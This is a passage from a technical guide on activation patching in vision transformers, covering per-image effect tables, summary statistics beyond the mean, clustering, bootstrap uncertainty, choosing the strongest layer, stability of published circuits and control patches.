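| The model's ordinary accuracy rose by 14 points | No | A probability can rise without changing the prediction, and a small rise can change it |
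| The patch helped on most photographs | No | Large effects on a minority can produce the same mean |
| The layer matters more than another layer with a mean of 0.05 | Only on average and for this experiment | Another metric, corruption or direction can reverse the order |
| Corrupting the layer in the colour runs would lower the probability by 0.14 | No | Noising can give a very different effect |
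| The layer supplies 0.14 independently of the other layers | No | Its effect includes whatever later layers do with the restored activation while the rest is corrupted |
| A second layer with a mean of zero has no effect | No | Its effects may cancel between photographs, or appear only when other layers are clean |
| The layer processes colour | Not by itself | The patch may restore other things that the greyscale conversion disturbed |

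## How should per-image effects be measured and reported?

*Activation Patching in Vision Transformers* had to compute an effect for every photograph before averaging, so keeping the separate results would have required only storage. Repeating its greyscale experiment with the same number of photographs could answer many of the questions that the averages leave open.

### One row per image and layer

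To repeat the experiment, a researcher picks 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that the model never saw in training, 100 from each class. She restores the attention output of one layer at a time, for every token. This takes 14,000 runs, including the colour and greyscale runs. Testing the MLP outputs as well takes another 12,000.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping the results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric. Three rows might look like this (the numbers are invented):

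| Photograph | Layer | Probability in grey | Probability after patch | Effect in probability | Effect in margin | Predicted class after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 4 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.59 | deer |
| Deer | 5 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.59 | cat |
| Automobile | 4 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 | automobile |

The last two patches add similar amounts to the margin, but one raises the probability about five times as much as the other. Storing all ten logits from every run is even better, because the researcher can then compute any of these metrics later, including a logit difference with a foil she hadn't thought of. This takes little storage, since 14,000 runs produce only 140,000 numbers.

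Two quick tests catch most coding mistakes. Patching a greyscale run with its own activations should leave its output unchanged, and replacing its whole residual stream at any layer with the colour run's should reproduce the colour run's output.

### Total effects first

An indirect effect of 0.04 is most of the total effect if removing the colour lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.05, but very little of it if the drop is 0.60. The report should therefore begin with the model's accuracy and average probability of the correct class in colour and in grey, and with the spread of the total effects. It should give separate results for photographs that the model misclassifies in colour, because restoring their clean activations may restore a mistake.

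The researcher should report every result twice, once for all the photographs and once for only those where the greyscale conversion harmed the model's prediction, for example by lowering the probability of the correct class by at least 0.10. She should fix this threshold before looking at the results for the layers and state how many photographs it excludes.

If we leave out unharmed photographs, the mean describes only photographs on which this model relies on colour, not CIFAR-10 photographs in general. Another model would rely on colour in different photographs, so the two models' means would describe different sets of images.

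Selecting harmed photographs also favours positive effects, because their probability in grey tends to be low and a patch can raise it much further than lower it. A threshold in probability can miss real damage. If removing the colour lowers the margin from 8 to 4, the probability falls by only 0.018, so repeating the selection with a threshold in margins is worthwhile.

Dividing each photograph's effect by its total effect doesn't remove the need to select photographs, because the result is unstable when the total effect is close to zero. *Where To Look?* scores patches this way and notes that the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Rai and colleagues had to drop one comparison between circuits because the divisor was close to zero. Resampling the test prompts could shift that score by about 122 percentage points, compared with less than 22 for every other score they used. The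 ratio of means is safer, as long as the selected photographs all have clearly positive total effects.

### What to print beside the mean

Suppose that restoring one layer raises the probability by 0.40 on 200 photographs, does nothing on 500 and lowers it by 0.10 on 300.

| Summary | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.05 | Gains and losses that cancel |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | −0.10, 0, 0.40 | Which photographs are at each end |
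| Share with positive and negative effects | 20% and 30% | The size of the effects |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.11 | The direction of the effects |

The mean effect is positive although the patch harms more photographs than it helps. Gains and losses can be calculated from the mean (0.05) and the mean absolute effect (0.11). Gains add (0.11 + 0.05)/2 = 0.08 to the mean, and losses subtract (0.11 − 0.05)/2 = 0.03. The shares of photographs helped and harmed need a cut-off for "no effect", such as 0.01. Without one, a change of 0.0001 counts as much as a change of 0.40.

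A scatter plot with one point per photograph and one layer's indirect effect on each axis shows whether patching either layer raises the probability of the correct class for the same photographs. Separate percentiles for each layer don't show this. Both layers can have a 90th percentile of 0.40 whether the large effects occur on the same 200 photographs or on a different 200 for each layer.

A histogram of each photograph's strongest layer shows how many photographs peak where the average does, which the greyscale study left open. Probability, log-probability and margin all give the same histogram, because they put the layers of any one photograph in the same order. But the histogram ignores how far ahead the strongest layer is. A photograph with effects of 0.31 and 0.30 at two layers counts the same as one with effects of 0.60 and 0.01, and so does a photograph on which no layer has a noticeable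 effect. She can leave out photographs whose largest effect is below 0.05, and report the strongest layer's typical lead over the second-strongest.

Results by class can reveal a layer that matters only for one class, such as frogs, but they hide differences between photographs within a class. They are also less precise. Each class has only 100 photographs, so the confidence intervals are about three times as wide as those for all the photographs together. Ten classes and 12 layers give 120 means, and even if every true mean were zero, about six of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance.

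### Looking for groups of images

The researcher can cluster the photographs by their profiles, the lists of 12 effects, to find groups that cut across the classes. The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each profile to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of the profiles assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means run on raw probability effects may mostly separate large effects from small ones. For example, effects of 0.30 and 0.10 at two layers are in the same proportion as effects of 0.03 and 0.01, but the algorithm may put them in different clusters. Using margins reduces this problem. Dividing each profile by its overall size also helps, but photographs with almost no effect at any layer must be removed first, because the division would magnify trivial differences between them.

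K-means returns k clusters even if the data form one smooth cloud. To choose the number of clusters, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be if the points were scattered evenly over the same range. This gave too many clusters for their smaller, single-task datasets, so for those they used the number of prompt variants they had written. They treated the clusters as hypotheses, and used 60% of the prompts to find circuits, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

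The same division would give 600 photographs for finding clusters, 200 for choosing the number of clusters and 200 for testing. The researcher should test whether restoring a cluster's own strongest layer helps its held-out photographs more than restoring the layer that is strongest overall. If she assigns held-out photographs to clusters by their denoising effects and then tests those same effects, each cluster's own layer will do well almost automatically. She could instead assign them by their noising effects and test the denoising effects. She should also compare the clusters' starting margins, because clusters that differ mainly in how confident the model was on the grey images may reflect softmax rather than different uses of colour.

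### How precise is the mean?

Suppose one layer has a mean effect of 0.04 over 1,000 photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the mean is 0.25/√1000 = 0.0079, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0079, or about 0.025 to 0.055. We can be fairly sure that restoring the layer helps on average in the population the photographs came from.

Yet if the effects are normally distributed, about 44% of the photographs have a negative effect, because zero is only 0.16 standard deviations below the mean. With 100,000 photographs, the interval would shrink to less than 0.002 on either side of the mean, but the share with a negative effect would still be about 44%. Real effects are unlikely to be exactly normal, since many may lie close to zero, so a researcher should count the negative effects rather than estimate their share from the standard deviation.

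The standard-error formula works for a mean but not for a median or the ratio of two means. The bootstrap works for all three. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the basic version, in which one draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate. After many repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows the sampling error. In the book's example, a mean of 100 observations, the bootstrap and the formula give almost the same answer.

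The researcher should resample whole photographs, keeping all 12 effects of each one together. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this kind of procedure a cluster bootstrap, because it draws related observations as a group. Keeping the effects together matters most when comparing layers. Suppose the effects at two layers each have a standard deviation of 0.25 across photographs and are correlated at 0.9. The 95% interval for the difference between their means is then ±0.007. Resampling the layers separately would give ±0.022, and a real difference of 0.015 would look like noise.

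### Choosing the strongest layer

When one layer has the highest mean in a sample, part of its lead is usually due to chance. Suppose all 12 layers have a true mean of 0.04 and independent sampling errors. With 1,000 photographs, the highest sample mean would be about 0.053 on average. With 100 photographs from a single class, it would be about 0.081, about twice the true value. Real layers are measured on the same photographs, so their errors are probably correlated and the exaggeration is probably smaller.

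The researcher can avoid this by splitting the photographs at random, choosing the strongest layer on one half and estimating its effect on the other. The estimate is then less precise, with a standard error of 0.011 instead of 0.008 in the example above. She can also swap the halves and repeat the procedure. If the strongest layer differs between the halves, the data don't identify a single strongest layer, and she should say so.

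The bootstrap is less reliable for choosing the strongest layer than for estimating a mean. *Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (2020) proves that it can fail, even with unlimited data, for estimates that are sensitive to small changes. The choice of layer is sensitive in this way when two layers are almost tied. If layer 4 comes first in 70% of the resamples, the ranking is unstable, but this doesn't mean layer 4 has a 70% chance of being the strongest.

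### How stable are published circuits?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied the bootstrap to circuits in language models. They argue that a component's average effect over a dataset is an estimate of its average effect over all the inputs and corruptions the dataset could have contained, so researchers should report the estimate's uncertainty.

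They first patched every connection in GPT-2 small directly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. They take this as evidence that the effect is "a volatile random variable", but the effects in the example above vary far more, with a standard deviation six times the mean. If a connection's effects were normally distributed with a standard deviation half the mean, only about 2% would have the opposite sign to the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a cruder approximation than EAP-IG, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

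Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of model and task, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each sample. The table gives the circuits' average Jaccard index.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Singular or plural verb | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Naming a later year | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

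They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations meets this threshold, and the overall average is 0.56.

New datasets from the same generator gave more stable circuits, with an average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise affects the details of a circuit more than changes in the prompts do. This comparison is hard to interpret because new datasets also contain sampling noise, so they should vary about as much as bootstrap samples. For Llama-3.2-1B on the John-and-Mary sentences, the circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. This suggests that something else differed between the two experiments.

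The choice of average also affected which circuit was found. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the reference circuit was found by summing scores over prompts and patching in mean activations. Patching in activations from the corrupted prompt instead produced a circuit whose overlap with the reference was 0.57. Also replacing the summed score with the median reduced the overlap to 0.09.

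These figures probably overstate the problem for a study of 12 layers. A circuit includes only connections whose scores pass a cut-off, so a tiny change in a score can add or remove one, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections. Some of the instability comes from approximating the effects with gradients. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts each and found that a more accurate way of adding up the gradients made the circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG did, and often more stable. Direct patching avoids the approximation error but still has sampling error.

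### Control patches

You can't tell from a confidence interval whether a patch worked for the wrong reason. Three controls help check for this, and together they add 37,000 runs to the original 14,000.

**Patching from an unrelated image** takes 12,000 runs. The researcher replaces the layer's activations in the grey deer's run with those from a colour photograph of something else, such as a truck. If the real patch raises the probability of "deer" by 0.35 and the truck's activations raise it by 0.10, some of the 0.35 may come from weakening the evidence for "cat" rather than from the deer's colours.

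The choice of source image affects the result. Activations from a truck can also add evidence for "truck", which lowers the probability of "deer" and makes the control's effect look too small. A colour photograph of another deer tests whether the patch restores this animal's colours or just general evidence for the class. Using both kinds of source is best, with several images of each if time allows. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists the choice of source, controls and statistical rigour among the points that research on patching methods has emphasised.

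Also patching in the other direction (noising, 12,000 runs) lets the researcher report the interaction for each photograph and not just its mean, where positive and negative values can cancel. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* patches in both directions as part of its basic design.

The two patching directions sometimes agree. When Huang and Chang reversed their middle-layer patch of the square that appears in both images, the model's count changed from two to one. The denoising result and this one together are better evidence that the square's token carries information about the total than either is alone.

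**Using a second corruption** takes 13,000 runs, because the corrupted images need their own runs. The students suggested blurring the photographs to study edges, using silhouettes to study texture, and adding noise to study which layers matter in general. Changing the hue is more useful for checking a claim about colour, because it alters the colours without removing them. If a layer has a large effect with greyscale images but none with changed hues, it may respond to whether a photograph has colour rather than to which colours it has.

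The edit can also be narrower. *V-SEAM* (2025), a study of vision-language models, changes particular attributes, objects or relations in an image before patching. A researcher could, for example, recolour the deer and leave the forest unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such small changes for exploratory work, partly because when the corruption is broad, denoising one component often has too small an effect to notice.

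Image studies that use noise should show each layer's effects at several noise levels, because the level can change the results. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a language model can sometimes still give the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than usual. Méloux and colleagues tried nine levels on GPT-2 small, from 0.01 to 5, and found that the circuit changed with the level and that the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. An image study should also use several random draws per photograph, so that readers can separate differences between photographs from differences between draws.
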